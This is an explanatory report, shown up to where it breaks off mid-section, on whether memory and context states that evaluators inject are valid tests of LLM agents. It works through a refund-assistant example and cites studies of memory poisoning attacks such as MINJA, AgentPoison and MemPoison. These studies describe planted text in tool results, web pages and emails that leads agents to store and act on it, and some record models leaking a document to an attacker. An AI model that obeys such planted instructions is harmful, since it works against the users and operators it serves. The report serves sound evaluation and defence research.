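# Whether injected memory and context states are valid test cases for LLM agents

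## What is an injected state, and why do evaluators use one?

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by taking actions, such as searching a database or sending an email, and reading the results. Many agents also have a memory store, which keeps records after a conversation ends so that the agent can use them even weeks later. Developers and outside researchers test whether these agents use their memory well and whether they stay safe when some of it is wrong.

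An agent's next action depends on its state, which includes the records in its memory store, the text in its context window (everything the model can read at that moment) and the condition of the systems around it, such as an inbox or an order database. To test how an agent behaves in a particular state, an evaluator can run it until it reaches that state. This may take a long time, so many evaluators write a record into the memory store themselves, or give the model a conversation it never had, and start the test from there. A state created this way is called an injected state. Many published results on agent memory and safety come from tests that start in an injected state, so readers need to know whether the agent would behave the same way in ordinary use.

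### How an agent with memory works

Suppose a supervisor tells an online shop's customer-support assistant on Monday that refunds above €100 need a manager's approval. On Thursday, a customer asks for €140 back for a broken lamp. The language model has learned nothing since Monday, and Thursday's conversation starts with a fresh context window. If the assistant asks a manager, it does so because the rule was saved to the memory store and then retrieved.

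Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for harmful text that ends up in agent memory, put this into two formulas. Write M_t for the memory store after session t. Before the session, the system searches the store left by the previous session and picks out records that fit the new request:

c_t = R(M_{t-1}, request)

After the session, it turns what happened into records:

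M_t = U(M_{t-1}, session t)

R is retrieval, for which Yang and colleagues use the letter ρ. U is the write path, the steps by which an interaction becomes a stored record. On Thursday the whole loop runs like this:

1. Retrieve. R searches the store with the customer's request and returns the supervisor's rule, perhaps with an old note about lamps. The system places both in front of the request.
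2. Act. The model reads all of this and looks up the order.
3. Observe. The order system returns a price of €140. The agent can go back and forth between acting and observing many times before it gives its final answer.
4. Write. The session closes, and U adds a record such as "€140 refunded after manager's approval".

Both writing (U) and retrieval (R) can lose information. A write path that extracts short facts might keep "refunds need approval" and drop the €100. Yang and colleagues planted a text in a tool result and checked whether five memory systems stored it. Four kept at least a recognisable part of it in about 98% of runs or more; Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts, did so in 61%. Retrieval can fail even after a perfect write. In one banking run they inspected, the store held the planted text word for word, but the search results left it out.

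The loop also makes later records depend on earlier ones. Monday's write affects what R returns, which affects what the assistant does and what it records on Thursday. After a month of sessions, the store is full of the results of the agent's own earlier choices, so a store that an evaluator fills by hand may be one that no run would have produced.

### Where an evaluator can step in

Suppose the shop wants to know what the assistant does after it has wrongly learned that refunds up to €500 need no approval. The evaluator can intervene in four places, and each intervention removes a different part of the agent's work.

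| Place | In the refund example | What the agent no longer does itself |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the memory store | Add the €500 rule as a finished record | Hold the conversation and write the record |
| A replayed conversation history | Supply a transcript in which a supervisor states the €500 rule | Choose its own replies in that conversation |
| The model's own earlier turns | Insert a turn in which the assistant has already promised the refund | Decide whether to promise it |
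| Content in the environment | Put the €500 rule on a help page that the assistant will open | Nothing, once it opens the page |

Writing directly into the store sets M_{t-1} and leaves retrieval and action to the agent. Some tests instead paste the record into the context window, which also skips the retrieval step, R. Whether anyone outside the laboratory could do the same is a separate question. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) groups published attacks by the access an attacker needs, from write access to the record collection to control of a web page that the agent happens to visit. It adds that the success rates in these studies are not directly comparable because each study uses its own protocol and denominator.

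Memory benchmarks usually replay recorded conversations. *AMemGym* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2026) compares its own interactive benchmark with seven earlier ones and classes all seven as static, meaning that every assistant gets the same finished conversation and then answers questions about it. Such data is off-policy because another model, a person or a script produced it, whereas on-policy data comes from the agent under test. A replay can still exercise part of the agent. Yang and colleagues ran 31 recorded histories, each with about 48 sessions and 500 messages, through each memory system's own write operations before the tasks began, so each system wrote its own records of the conversations.

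A prefill is text that evaluators insert as if the model had written it. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), a study of whether models recognise their own output, describes it as text that researchers place in the response field before the model starts generating. It may be the first few words of a reply or, in a long agent transcript, many earlier turns. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) lists several uses: tests of whether a model continues misconduct already under way, replays of agent transcripts, studies of jailbreaks (attempts to get past a model's refusals), control schemes and experiments on a model's persona.

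Placing content in the environment is the least intrusive form of injection. In the main *MemoryDojo* tests, the evaluator appends a text to a single tool result, then lets ordinary tasks continue without interference. The agent may ignore the text, U may drop it, and R may never return it. However, the evaluator has still decided in advance that the agent will encounter the text.

### Why not wait for the state to occur?

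One reason to inject a state is control. If the assistant pays out €300 in a live run, the cause might be the wrong rule, an insistent customer or some other record. An evaluator who runs the same request with and without the €500 rule in the memory store changes only that rule. Lin and colleagues describe a study, MemHarm, that pairs clean and edited memories and measures how much worse the agent performs on the same task with the edited one.

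Cheng and colleagues use injection for a related purpose, to separate forgetting from poor reasoning. They give the assistant the correct facts about the user at question time, which bypasses retrieval, and treat the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. The memory score is then

(overall accuracy − random accuracy) / (upper bound − random accuracy)

In a hypothetical test, an assistant scores 55% using its own memory. Guessing would score 25%, and perfect memory, simulated by injecting the relevant facts, would score 85%. The assistant's memory score is therefore (55 − 25) / (85 − 25), or one half. Without the injected facts, evaluators couldn't tell how many of the 45 missing points were due to memory errors.

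Reusing a finished transcript also takes far less computation than holding new conversations with each assistant. In the smaller of two *AMemGym* configurations, 20 simulated users each go through ten periods of changing circumstances, and the conversations need a context window of more than 128,000 tokens (word fragments). The larger one needs more than 512,000. Another language model plays the user throughout, and all the conversations must be repeated for each new assistant. But a transcript must first be produced, and Cheng and colleagues count manual curation among the drawbacks of static benchmarks because it is expensive and does not scale.

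An injected state also makes tests easier to repeat. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so two runs from the same starting point drift apart and may leave different records. A saved state gives every run the same start. MemSecBench, another benchmark in the survey by Lin and colleagues, starts its tests of harmful action and of repair from one verified memory state. But an identical start does not guarantee a fair comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack success rates, argues that applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. A record in the natural format of one memory system may be unusual in another, in which case the two agents have not faced the same test.

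The strongest reason is probably rarity. Say the wrong refund rule enters the assistant's memory in one session out of 10,000, independently each time. The chance that n sessions go by without it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^n

The chance of missing the state in all n sessions falls to 5% when n reaches ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999), or about 29,956, so an evaluator needs roughly 30,000 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. One sighting is little use for estimating how the assistant usually reacts. Seeing the state a hundred times would take about a million sessions on average, but only a hundred with injection. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* describes prefills as attractive because they put a model into a rare state without anyone having to elicit it naturally.

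### Valid for which claim?

It is tempting to ask whether an injected state is a valid test, full stop. Measurement theorists mostly avoid the question in that form. On the argument-based view, which comes from educational and psychological testing, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and the use someone makes of it. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, bring this view to machine learning and write it as

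M ∧ A → I

where M is the measurement, A a set of assumptions and I the inference that somebody wants to draw. The definition used from here on follows them: a result is valid for a stated claim when the result, together with assumptions for which there is evidence, supports that claim. The same result can be valid for one claim and not for another.

Their case study of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs, gives an example. When researchers rebuilt the test set using the original method, image classifiers did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking stayed the same. ImageNet scores were therefore decent evidence of which classifier was better, but poor evidence of how often any of them would be right on new photographs.

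With injected states, two claims are easy to confuse:

- Given this state, the agent does X.
- In use, the agent does X.

A conditional rate, the share of runs with X once the state is in place, supports the claim about a given state. The claim about use needs an end-to-end rate, in which the agent must first reach the state by itself. Suppose the assistant wrongly pays out in 40 of 100 sessions that start with the €500 rule in memory, a conditional rate of 40%. If the rule gets into memory once in 10,000 sessions, and the assistant then behaves as it did in the test, the end-to-end rate is 0.4 × 1/10,000, or 4 in 100,000 sessions. Both rates are valid. The shop's engineers may care about the 40%, because it shows that nothing downstream catches the error. The finance department wants the 4 in 100,000, which at ten million sessions a year still comes to 400 wrong payments.

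Published results show that an attack's success rate once its text is retrieved can be much higher than its overall rate. In the *MemoryDojo* runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and unoptimised planted texts, agents with the Graphiti and Memora memory systems followed the text in 23.2% and 23.7% of later tasks in which retrieval had returned some of it. Over all later tasks, the rates were 7.8% and 20.4%, because Graphiti returned the text in a third of those tasks and Memora in 86%. A test that pasted the text into the context window would have found the two systems about equally exposed. Lin and colleagues cite a similar gap for InjecMEM, an attack that succeeded in 76.6% of cases given retrieval and 35.6% when retrieval had to happen as well. Even the lower *MemoryDojo* rates apply only to agents that have encountered the planted text, since every agent in the runs does so by design.

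A test that uses an injected state can lack construct validity or ecological validity, two terms used in research on LLM benchmarks. Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what it is supposed to measure. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) describes it as how well an experimental setting relates to a research claim. Ecological validity, one part of external validity, is the relevance of a test to real-world settings. In this report, the term for it is transfer, meaning agreement between a test result and what happens in realistic use.

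Benchmark builders seldom check whether results carry over to more realistic settings. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024, so it misses most tests of agent memory, which may be better or worse.

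The remedy that this literature proposes is to begin with the claim. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, build their framework around this, and Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide to the same work for policymakers, warns against concluding from a set of olympiad problems that a system reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Freiesleben and Zezulka break the work into four steps, which fit the refund test well:

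1. State the inference. "In use, the assistant pays out too much because of wrong rules in its memory."
2. List what must hold. Sessions must produce such records, in wording close to the injected one; retrieval must return them for refund requests; the assistant must treat a planted record as it treats its own.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition.
4. Cut the claim down to what the evidence supports. If nobody has checked how such records arise, what remains is "given this record, the assistant pays out in 40% of sessions".

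Filling the gaps with other people's studies carries a risk that Reynolds (2026) describes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Two inferences can each have good support while the chain that joins them has none, because the second study may not start from what the first one ended with. Suppose one team finds that assistants store a wrong refund rule from a help page in 60% of runs, and another finds that an assistant with a planted rule pays out in 40%. Multiplying gives an estimate that the help page leads to a payout in 24% of runs. But the first team's assistants may have stored "a help page mentions a €500 limit", while the second team planted "Company policy: approve all refunds up to €500". An assistant that obeys the second record may well question the first. The 24% estimate is justified only if someone shows that the assistant reacts to both records in the same way.

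## How does a state reached through use differ from one that was put there?

An assistant that stored "a help page mentions a €500 limit" during ordinary sessions and an assistant with a planted company policy both hold a wrong refund rule, but perhaps no session could ever produce the second state. If so, a test that plants the policy measures what the assistant does in a situation that will not come up.

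### Which states can an agent reach?

Suppose the shop starts its assistant with an empty memory store and lets n sessions go by. Customers and supervisors write messages, the assistant opens web pages and looks up orders, and the write path U turns each session into records. Nobody edits the store by hand. The reachable set contains every state that can result:

Reach(n) = {s : some sequence of permitted inputs leads to s after n sessions with probability above zero}

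The set is specific to one agent, one environment and one write path. If the shop replaces a write path that saves whole messages with one that extracts short facts, the set may no longer include records in a supervisor's exact words.

The idea of a reachable set comes from control theory. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applies it to conversations with language and image models, but its reachable set contains measurable properties of the output, such as length, not whole states.

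Taken literally, the definition excludes very little. According to *Taming AI Bots* (2023), a paper on controlling language models, a well-trained model can reach any meaningful sentence with non-zero probability. So if a language model writes the records, almost any refund rule, however absurd, could end up in the store. Only the ordinary code around the model can rule a state out completely. For example, if that code stamps every record with a session number, no record can lack one.

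*GenCtrl* gets round this with a threshold p, and treats any outcome less probable than p as negligible. It also gives the number of independent runs m after which an evaluator can be confident, at level 1 − δ, of having seen every outcome above the threshold at least once. With N categories of outcome,

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

Suppose an evaluator sorts refund records into 20 kinds. With enough runs, the evaluator can treat any kind that never turns up as rarer than a chosen threshold. At 95% confidence, this takes 5,989 runs for a threshold of 1 in 1,000 and almost 60,000 for 1 in 10,000. Each run has to cover all n sessions, so even the 1 in 1,000 threshold requires 5,989 × n sessions.

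The threshold also depends on who supplies the inputs. Six thousand runs with ordinary customers may never produce the €500 rule, while a fraudster who tries one wording after another gets it into the memory store in an afternoon. The same state can therefore be too rare to matter in a test of everyday reliability but easy to reach in a security test.

### Impossible, rare and typical states

An injected state can be impossible, possible but rare, or typical.

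Suppose the shop's software stamps each record with the number of the session that produced it. An evaluator adds the record "Refunds up to €500 need no approval" and leaves the number blank. No permitted interaction can produce a record without a session number, so the state is impossible.

The same sentence can also enter memory through normal use. During a product recall, a supervisor tells the assistant that until Friday it may refund faulty lamps up to €500 without approval. The write path keeps the amount but drops the restriction to faulty lamps and the Friday deadline. This might happen in one session out of 10,000, the figure assumed earlier, so the state is rare but possible.

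In a more ordinary state, the write path has shortened "refunds above €100 need a manager's approval" to "refunds need approval", and the record sits among dozens of notes about past orders. Many memory stores might look like this after a month. The assistant asks managers to approve even €5 refunds or, because the record no longer mentions managers, sometimes approves a refund itself.

The grade applies to the whole state, not just the sentence the evaluator cares about, which is why the €500 rule appears in two of these examples. An evaluator can sometimes turn an impossible state into a rare one by supplying the missing session number and the conversation behind it. A result from a rare state supports a claim about what the agent does *given* that state, while a result from an impossible state also needs an argument that the impossible detail doesn't affect what the agent does.

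### How large can the error be?

Let d(s) be the share of sessions in real use that begin in state s, and q(s) the share of test runs that begin there. Let f(s), a number between 0 and 1, be the chance that the agent shows the behaviour from s. The rate in use is E_d f, the average of f weighted by d, and the test reports E_q f. The difference between them has a limit:

|E_d f − E_q f| ≤ TV(d, q) = ½ Σ |d(s) − q(s)|

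TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no state in common. The proof starts from the difference on the left, which is the sum of (d(s) − q(s)) × f(s) over all states. Because f lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest when f is 1 wherever d exceeds q and 0 elsewhere. It then equals the total amount by which d exceeds q. Both distributions add up to 1, so this total equals the total amount by which q exceeds d. Each is therefore half the sum of the absolute differences, which is TV.

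Some invented numbers show how this works. For round figures, the €500 rule is much more common here than before.

| State at the start of a session | Share in use (d) | Share in the test (q) | Chance of a wrong payout (f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct €100 rule | 90% | 50% | 1% |
| "Refunds need approval" | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| Wrong €500 rule | 1% | 50% | 40% |

In use, the assistant wrongly pays out in 0.9% + 0.9% + 0.4% = 2.2% of sessions. The test gives 20.5%, which is 18.3 percentage points too high. The total variation distance is ½ × (40 + 9 + 49) = 49 points, so the error is well within the bound. Multiplying the distance by the range of f (39 points) gives a tighter bound of 19.1 points. If an agent behaves almost identically in every state, the test result will therefore be close to the true rate whichever states the evaluator picks. But if none of the test states can occur in use,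 the distance is 100 points and the basic bound doesn't limit the error.

Reweighting can repair part of the damage. The evaluator multiplies each result by d(s)/q(s), so that a state counts as often as it occurs in use. Runs with the correct rule get a weight of 90/50 = 1.8, and runs with the €500 rule get 1/50 = 0.02. The corrected estimate is

50% × 1.8 × 1% + 50% × 0.02 × 40% = 1.3%

This is much closer to 2.2%, but still too low. The missing 0.9 points come from "refunds need approval", which the evaluator never tested, and weighting can't make up for runs that never happened. An impossible state has d(s) = 0, so its runs get zero weight in the estimate.

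*Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (Jiang, Dai and colleagues, 2021) uses this kind of correction to predict how people would rate a chat system from conversations held by other systems. It treats the conversation so far as the state and estimates the ratio from the recorded data. According to the paper, existing methods need data that sufficiently cover the states and actions of the system under test, which is hardly possible with language, so it uses a pretrained language model to ease the problem. The paper also points out that the lowest achievable squared error grows with the square of the ratio, so estimates are accurate only where the ratio is not too large. In the refund example, if the evaluator gave "refunds need approval" 5 runs out of 1,000, those 5 runs would have to represent 9% of all real sessions, so each would have a weight of 18.

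Agents with memory are harder to evaluate because two memory stores are hardly ever identical after a month of use. An evaluator has to group states before counting them, as the table does, and the weights are correct only if the agent behaves the same way in every state in a group. A planted €500 rule and one that the assistant stored itself may fall into the same row but have different values of f.

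### From a conversation to an action

For a wrong record to cause harm, the agent has to store it, find it again and act on it. The end-to-end rate is the product of three probabilities:

P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(acted on | retrieved)

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, use these three stages to study documents that plant false memories about a user. Say the €500 rule appears on a help page. The assistant stores it in 5% of the sessions in which it opens the page, a later refund request brings it back in 30% of cases, and the assistant then acts on it in 60%. The end-to-end rate is

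5% × 30% × 60% = 0.9%

An evaluator who writes the record directly into the store skips the step that succeeds 5% of the time and measures 30% × 60% = 18%. One who pastes the record into the context window also skips retrieval and measures 60%, which is 67 times the end-to-end rate of 0.9%.

There are still good reasons to measure the stages separately. Pulipaka and colleagues wanted to know where an attack fails and to have similar sample sizes for every model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the planted memories meant to trigger agent actions, too few to show much about how it would use them later. The researchers therefore tested retrieval and use on a common set of memories, then combined the stages into end-to-end rates. For related requests involving agent-action memories, these rates ranged from 3% to 66% across models.

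Reynolds's warning about joining inferences also applies here, because each factor has to be measured on the records that came through the previous stage. Suppose the help page has a cautious version, which mentions that some customers received €500 without approval, and a blunt version, which presents this as company policy. The assistant sees each equally often. It stores the cautious version in 8% of the sessions where it appears and the blunt one in 2%, and retrieves either in 30% of cases. It acts on the cautious record 30% of the time and on the blunt one 90% of the time. An evaluator who plants equal numbers of both measures an average of 60%. In use, four out of five stored records are cautious, so the average is (4 × 30% + 90%) / 5 = 42%. With an average storage rate of 5%, the end-to-end rate is 5% × 30% × 42% = 0.63%, while using the evaluator's 60% would give 0.9%.

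Rewording has a similar effect. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a write path may summarise, filter, compress or rewrite what it receives, and counts a write as successful if the relevant meaning survives. Yang and colleagues are more lenient in *MemoryDojo*. They sort stored entries into exact copies, transformed versions that keep the meaning, and fragments that keep only part of it, and count all three as written. But if the write path turns an instruction into information, which the assistant may note without obeying, P(acted on | retrieved) for the original wording is the wrong number to multiply by. Retrieval may change too, because many systems search by similarity of wording or meaning.

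The *MemoryDojo* results fit this explanation but don't prove it. With Mem0, which extracts facts, agents followed the unoptimised planted text in 13.9% of the later tasks that retrieved some of it, compared with 23% to 24% for the other four systems. But the systems also differ in how much they retrieve and what else they return with the planted text. Isolating the effect of rewording would require changing only the text of the record and keeping everything else fixed.

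The last factor, P(acted on | retrieved), also depends on what the user asks for. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) scored the storing of a malicious email rule and the later sending of an email separately. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent nothing to the attacker in 40 runs each, but this doesn't show that they are safe once the rule is in memory, because the user had asked only for a draft and the models almost never sent any email. In a small exploratory follow-up, the user supplied the content and asked the assistant to send it, and the three models leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs, respectively. P(acted on | retrieved) is therefore an average over later requests, and a test with the wrong requests can greatly underestimate it.

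### What does a forced state tend to lack?

An evaluator who adds a record by hand usually adds no related ones. If the assistant had learned the €500 rule three weeks ago, the store would probably also contain a conversation about it and notes on several refunds paid under it. Yang and colleagues tracked the records that later sessions added after a text was planted. Among later tasks that retrieved an unoptimised planted text, 18% to 40%, depending on the memory system, retrieved at least one copy or rewritten version from a later session. They suggest that several such records can make an instruction look like an established requirement. A planted record without them might therefore be less convincing than one that the assistant has been using for some time.

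A planted memory may also conflict with the environment. The planted rule allows €500, but the order system shows that every refund above €100 last month went to a manager. An assistant that checks the order history can spot this conflict, which would not exist if it had been following the wrong rule all month. Leong ran into a different mismatch in an early round of tests, where the models seemed safe but the document collection that the agent searched did not contain the malicious document. Later tests with the document in place overturned this result. Leong now counts such a test as valid evidence on memory poisoning only if the agent can retrieve the document through the channel it uses at the time of the attack.

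In a real store, the planted record also competes with existing ones. The original €100 rule is probably still there, and retrieval may return it first, or return both and leave the model to choose. A nearly empty test store removes that competition. *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* (Meng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by building each store through normal interaction before changing anything in it.

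Records created through use also have a provenance, which *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, defines as the source, timestamp and transformation that produced them. An evaluator's script may give fifty records the same timestamp or omit the source of a supervisor's instruction. An assistant that follows the newer of two rules then cannot tell which one is newer. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026), a framework that checks which evidence an agent used, calls an answer "state-invalid correct" if it is right but rests on evidence that was not available at the time in question or that the person concerned had no permission to see. Evaluators could run the same checks on the states they inject. A record dated Monday should not contain a fact from the following Thursday, and a customer's conversation should not produce a record that only supervisors can create.

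A planted record or reply is usually written in the style of the evaluator or another model. The assistant may write "Customer refunded, €140, manager OK", while the evaluator adds a full sentence that reads like a policy manual.

These gaps matter only if some part of the agent responds to them. If the memory system passes on a record's text without its date, a false timestamp cannot directly influence the model, although it may still affect a search that ranks recent records higher. Tracing a record from the store into the context window will show which details reach the model and therefore need to be right.

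### Two older fields with the same problem

Software testers have long had tools that call parts of a program directly, bypassing the user interface. These tools can easily reach deep into the code, but they can just as easily create situations that no user could. *Search-Based System Testing* (Gross, Fraser and Zeller, 2012) describes running one such tool, Randoop, on five open-source Java programs. All 181 failures it reported were false alarms. The technical report on the same work, *Exploring Realistic Program Behavior* (2012), traces them to 25 separate issues. One issue caused all 112 failures in an address-book program. The tool had created two address books and used a category from one in the other, whereas the real application only ever has one address book. It did this by calling permitted methods in a combination the application never uses, without overwriting any data directly.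 *Which Generated Test Failures Are Fault Revealing?* (Kim, Cheung and Kim, 2018) also identifies violations of such unstated assumptions as the main reason for false alarms.

Gross and colleagues addressed this by testing through the user interface, where every failure comes with a series of clicks that a user could repeat. Their tool found six errors in the same five programs. One was in a calculator that displays one thousand as "1,000" but cannot parse the comma when the user continues the calculation. This error closely resembles an agent's misreading of a record it wrote itself. A tester who had put a clean 1000 into the program's memory would have missed it. Tests with artificial states can therefore hide real failures as well as report false ones.

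The comparison with agents is limited. The researchers took three or four minutes to decide whether a user could cause a given failure, and the answer was yes or no. When a language model writes the memory, the answer is usually a probability. An attacker who breaks into the memory store can also create states that no customer could, and a security team may want to test exactly those. Testing through the normal user interface doesn't guarantee realism for agents either. If another language model plays the customer, the resulting state is reachable, but real customers may rarely produce it. And although a crash with two address books is not evidence about a program that has one, an assistant that obeys an impossible refund record might also obey a possible one, which would need to be tested.

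Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert, has a version of the problem that unfolds over time. Suppose a program learns to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a good driver. The recordings contain only the places where a good driver ends up. Once the program makes a mistake, it may find itself somewhere new and make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the mathematics. Let ε be the chance of a wrong action in the expert's states, T the number of steps, and the cost of each step at most 1. The program's total cost can exceed the expert's by up to

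T²ε

because there are T opportunities for a mistake and each can spoil up to T steps. If ε is instead the error rate in the states that the program itself reaches, the limit is

uTε

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. It is small when the expert can recover within a few steps. With 100 steps, an error rate of 0.1% and u = 1, the limits are 10 and 0.1. The same error rate allows a hundred times as much damage if the evaluator measured it in somebody else's states. A replayed transcript measures an assistant in somebody else's states too, and an assistant that does well there may do worse once its own small errors start to fill its memory.

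T²ε is only the worst case, though. Ross and colleagues note that some problems reach it, but that does not show that LLM agents come near it. Their learner knew only the expert's states, while a language model was trained on text about all sorts of mistakes and how people fix them, so it may recover from its own. For many of an agent's decisions, there is also no expert whose choice defines the right action. Memory could make matters worse than in a racing game, because each new game starts afresh, whereas a wrong refund rule stays in the store until something replaces it. The theory also covers only tests that make an agent look better than it is, but a test that starts with a planted record can just as easily make it look worse, like the one that gave 60% for something that happens in 0.9% of cases.

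## Does a record written straight into memory behave like one the agent stored itself?

An evaluator can write "Refunds up to €500 need no approval" straight into the shop assistant's memory. To store the same record itself, the assistant would have to decide that something is worth saving, pick out the rule, put it into words and fit it in with its existing records. The rule can change or get lost at each of these steps, so the assistant's own record may differ from the planted one or may not exist. Several attack studies from 2026 measured parts of this process, and their results give some idea of when skipping it matters.

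### From a message to a record

Something has to trigger the write. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which this happens:

- **An explicit instruction.** A supervisor says "remember this rule", and the assistant saves what it heard.
- **A standing policy.** The system prompt, which holds the developer's fixed instructions to the model, tells it to save anything important. The model decides what counts as important.
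- **Compaction.** The context window fills up or the session ends, so the system summarises the conversation and keeps the summary.
- **Experience.** The agent finishes a task and writes up the steps as a procedure for next time.

The model decides what the record contains in all but the first of the four cases, where the instruction does. An evaluator who writes directly into the store skips the model's decision, and so can't tell whether the assistant would have read the help page about €500 refunds and saved nothing.

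The next step is extraction, in which many memory systems use a language model to pick separate facts out of a conversation. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *MemPoison*, a study of attacks on such systems, that this step may drop text that seems unimportant or split one message into several records. For example, the supervisor's temporary rule says that faulty lamps qualify for refunds up to €500 until Friday. The system might store the limit in one record and the deadline in another, and a refund request might retrieve only the limit. With a direct write, the evaluator decides whether the two stay together.

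The system may also reword what it keeps. Of the three memory systems that Wang and colleagues tested, A-Mem adds tags and summaries, LangMem turns conversations into structured entries, and Mem0 extracts facts and uses them to update older records. All three retrieve records by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Rewording a record changes its embedding and therefore which requests retrieve it. A planted record keeps the evaluator's wording, which may match the test request unusually well.

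Finally, when the assistant stores a record itself, the system may merge it with a similar record, overwrite an older one with it, or drop it as a duplicate. If the evaluator adds the €500 rule directly to memory, both it and the €100 rule remain, whereas the assistant's own write path might have kept only one of them.

Records keep changing after they are stored. Wang and colleagues planted a record through conversation, then ran 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue while the memory system merged, updated or discarded records. After 40 rounds, the attack still worked in 90% to 95% of tests. But when the system merged records, accuracy on harmless questions fell from 93% after 10 rounds to 81% after 40, which the researchers attribute to summaries that blend related details or add unsupported ones. They designed their attack to survive this processing, so an ordinary wrong refund rule would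 probably change more than their planted record did.

### How much access do attack studies assume?

AgentPoison, published in 2024, assumes that the attacker can write to the agent's memory or knowledge base. The agent retrieves the planted records when a request contains a particular trigger phrase. Because the attack bypasses the agent's own process for storing records, its success rate gives no evidence about whether an agent would store such records itself.

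MINJA (2025) assumes a weaker attacker, who can only send queries, as any user could, and has to get the agent to store the harmful record itself. MINJA's developers reported that the agent stored the record in about 95% of attempts and that about 70% of attacks succeeded. But the victim has to use the same memory store as the attacker. Zou, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Poison Once, Exploit Forever*, call this unrealistic because users typically have their own memory. They make the same objection to CrAIBench, a set of attacks on agents that handle cryptocurrency. Wang and colleagues, however, point to assistants that a whole workplace shares, such as Anthropic's Claude Tag, which serves everyone in a Slack channel and builds up context for the channel. Whether an attacker could reach MINJA's states therefore depends on the product. It would be possible if all the support staff talk to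 one assistant, but not if every customer of the shop has a separate memory.

Wang and colleagues also planted their records by talking to the agent. Zou and colleagues, Pulipaka and colleagues, Dash and colleagues, and Leong let the attacker put text only where the agent may come across it, such as a web page, a document or an email. In principle, this leaves the most work to the agent, but researchers often take over some of that work to save money or get larger samples. In Leong's study, for example, the attacker controls only two documents. But in the first session the user asks the agent to look up compliance rules and save any it finds, so the agent doesn't have to decide for itself whether to write to memory. The collection also holds only three documents, and most searches returned all of them. The agent still has to decide what to store, but it is unlikely to miss the malicious text.

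### What happens when the memory system is selective?

If direct writing were a good substitute for the write path, an attack should work about as well on a system that selects and rewords what it stores as on one that stores every text unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the two kinds of system using a personal assistant, a medical agent and a financial agent. Each agent started with 2,000 harmless records and was tested on 100 questions. By default, each attack could add one record in a single turn of conversation. One version of each agent stored all text word for word, which comes close to a direct write.

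The table gives the share of test questions on which the agent's final answer followed the planted text, from the lowest to the highest of the three agents.

| Memory system | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores text word for word | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
| Mem0 | 0–2% | 3–14% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison almost stops working with LangMem and Mem0, and failed writes explain only part of this. On the medical agent with LangMem, the trigger and the harmful content both got into the store in 79% of attempts, but retrieval never ranked the poisoned record first for the test questions. The text survived in a form the attack could no longer use, for instance with the trigger in one record and the harmful content in another. Checking only whether the content was in memory would have missed this.

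Wang and colleagues also tested rewording more directly by having a language model paraphrase each record before storage and each question before retrieval. With all four paraphrasing models, AgentPoison failed every time, while MINJA still succeeded in 27% to 30% of tests and MemPoison in 77% to 89%. AgentPoison seems to depend on exact wording, which a direct write preserves.

This comparison needs caution because Wang and colleagues were promoting their own attack and had to adapt AgentPoison to conversation, which it was not designed for. MINJA may also have been at a disadvantage, since it normally works through a series of progressively shorter prompts and here had only one record in one turn. Even with word-for-word storage it reached only 45%, well below the 70% its developers reported. But all four rows used the same set-up, so the steep fall in AgentPoison's success from the first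 row to the last two is hard to explain without the write path. MemPoison's results also show that selection is a weak defence against an attacker who prepares for it.

The effect doesn't always go in the same direction. On the medical agent, MINJA succeeded in 6% of tests with word-for-word storage and 11% with A-Mem, a small difference. But retrieval put its record first in 6% of cases with word-for-word storage and 23% with A-Mem, so a processed record can be easier to retrieve than the original text.

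### A direct comparison on web agents

Zou and colleagues ran one of the few side-by-side tests of constructed and naturally produced memories. Their agents perform a task on one website, such as shopping for a games controller, and later a related task on another, such as looking for game reviews on a forum. A seller has put hidden instructions on the first site. The memory system stores the whole record of the first task, including every page the agent saw and every action it took, without selecting or rewording the text.

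For the main results, the researchers took the record of a normal run and inserted the hidden instructions into the relevant page. The agent had never seen these instructions during that run. The researchers also ran the full process for ten combinations of model and attack, letting the agents browse freely. The agents came across the hidden text in 58.5% to 77.7% of these runs.

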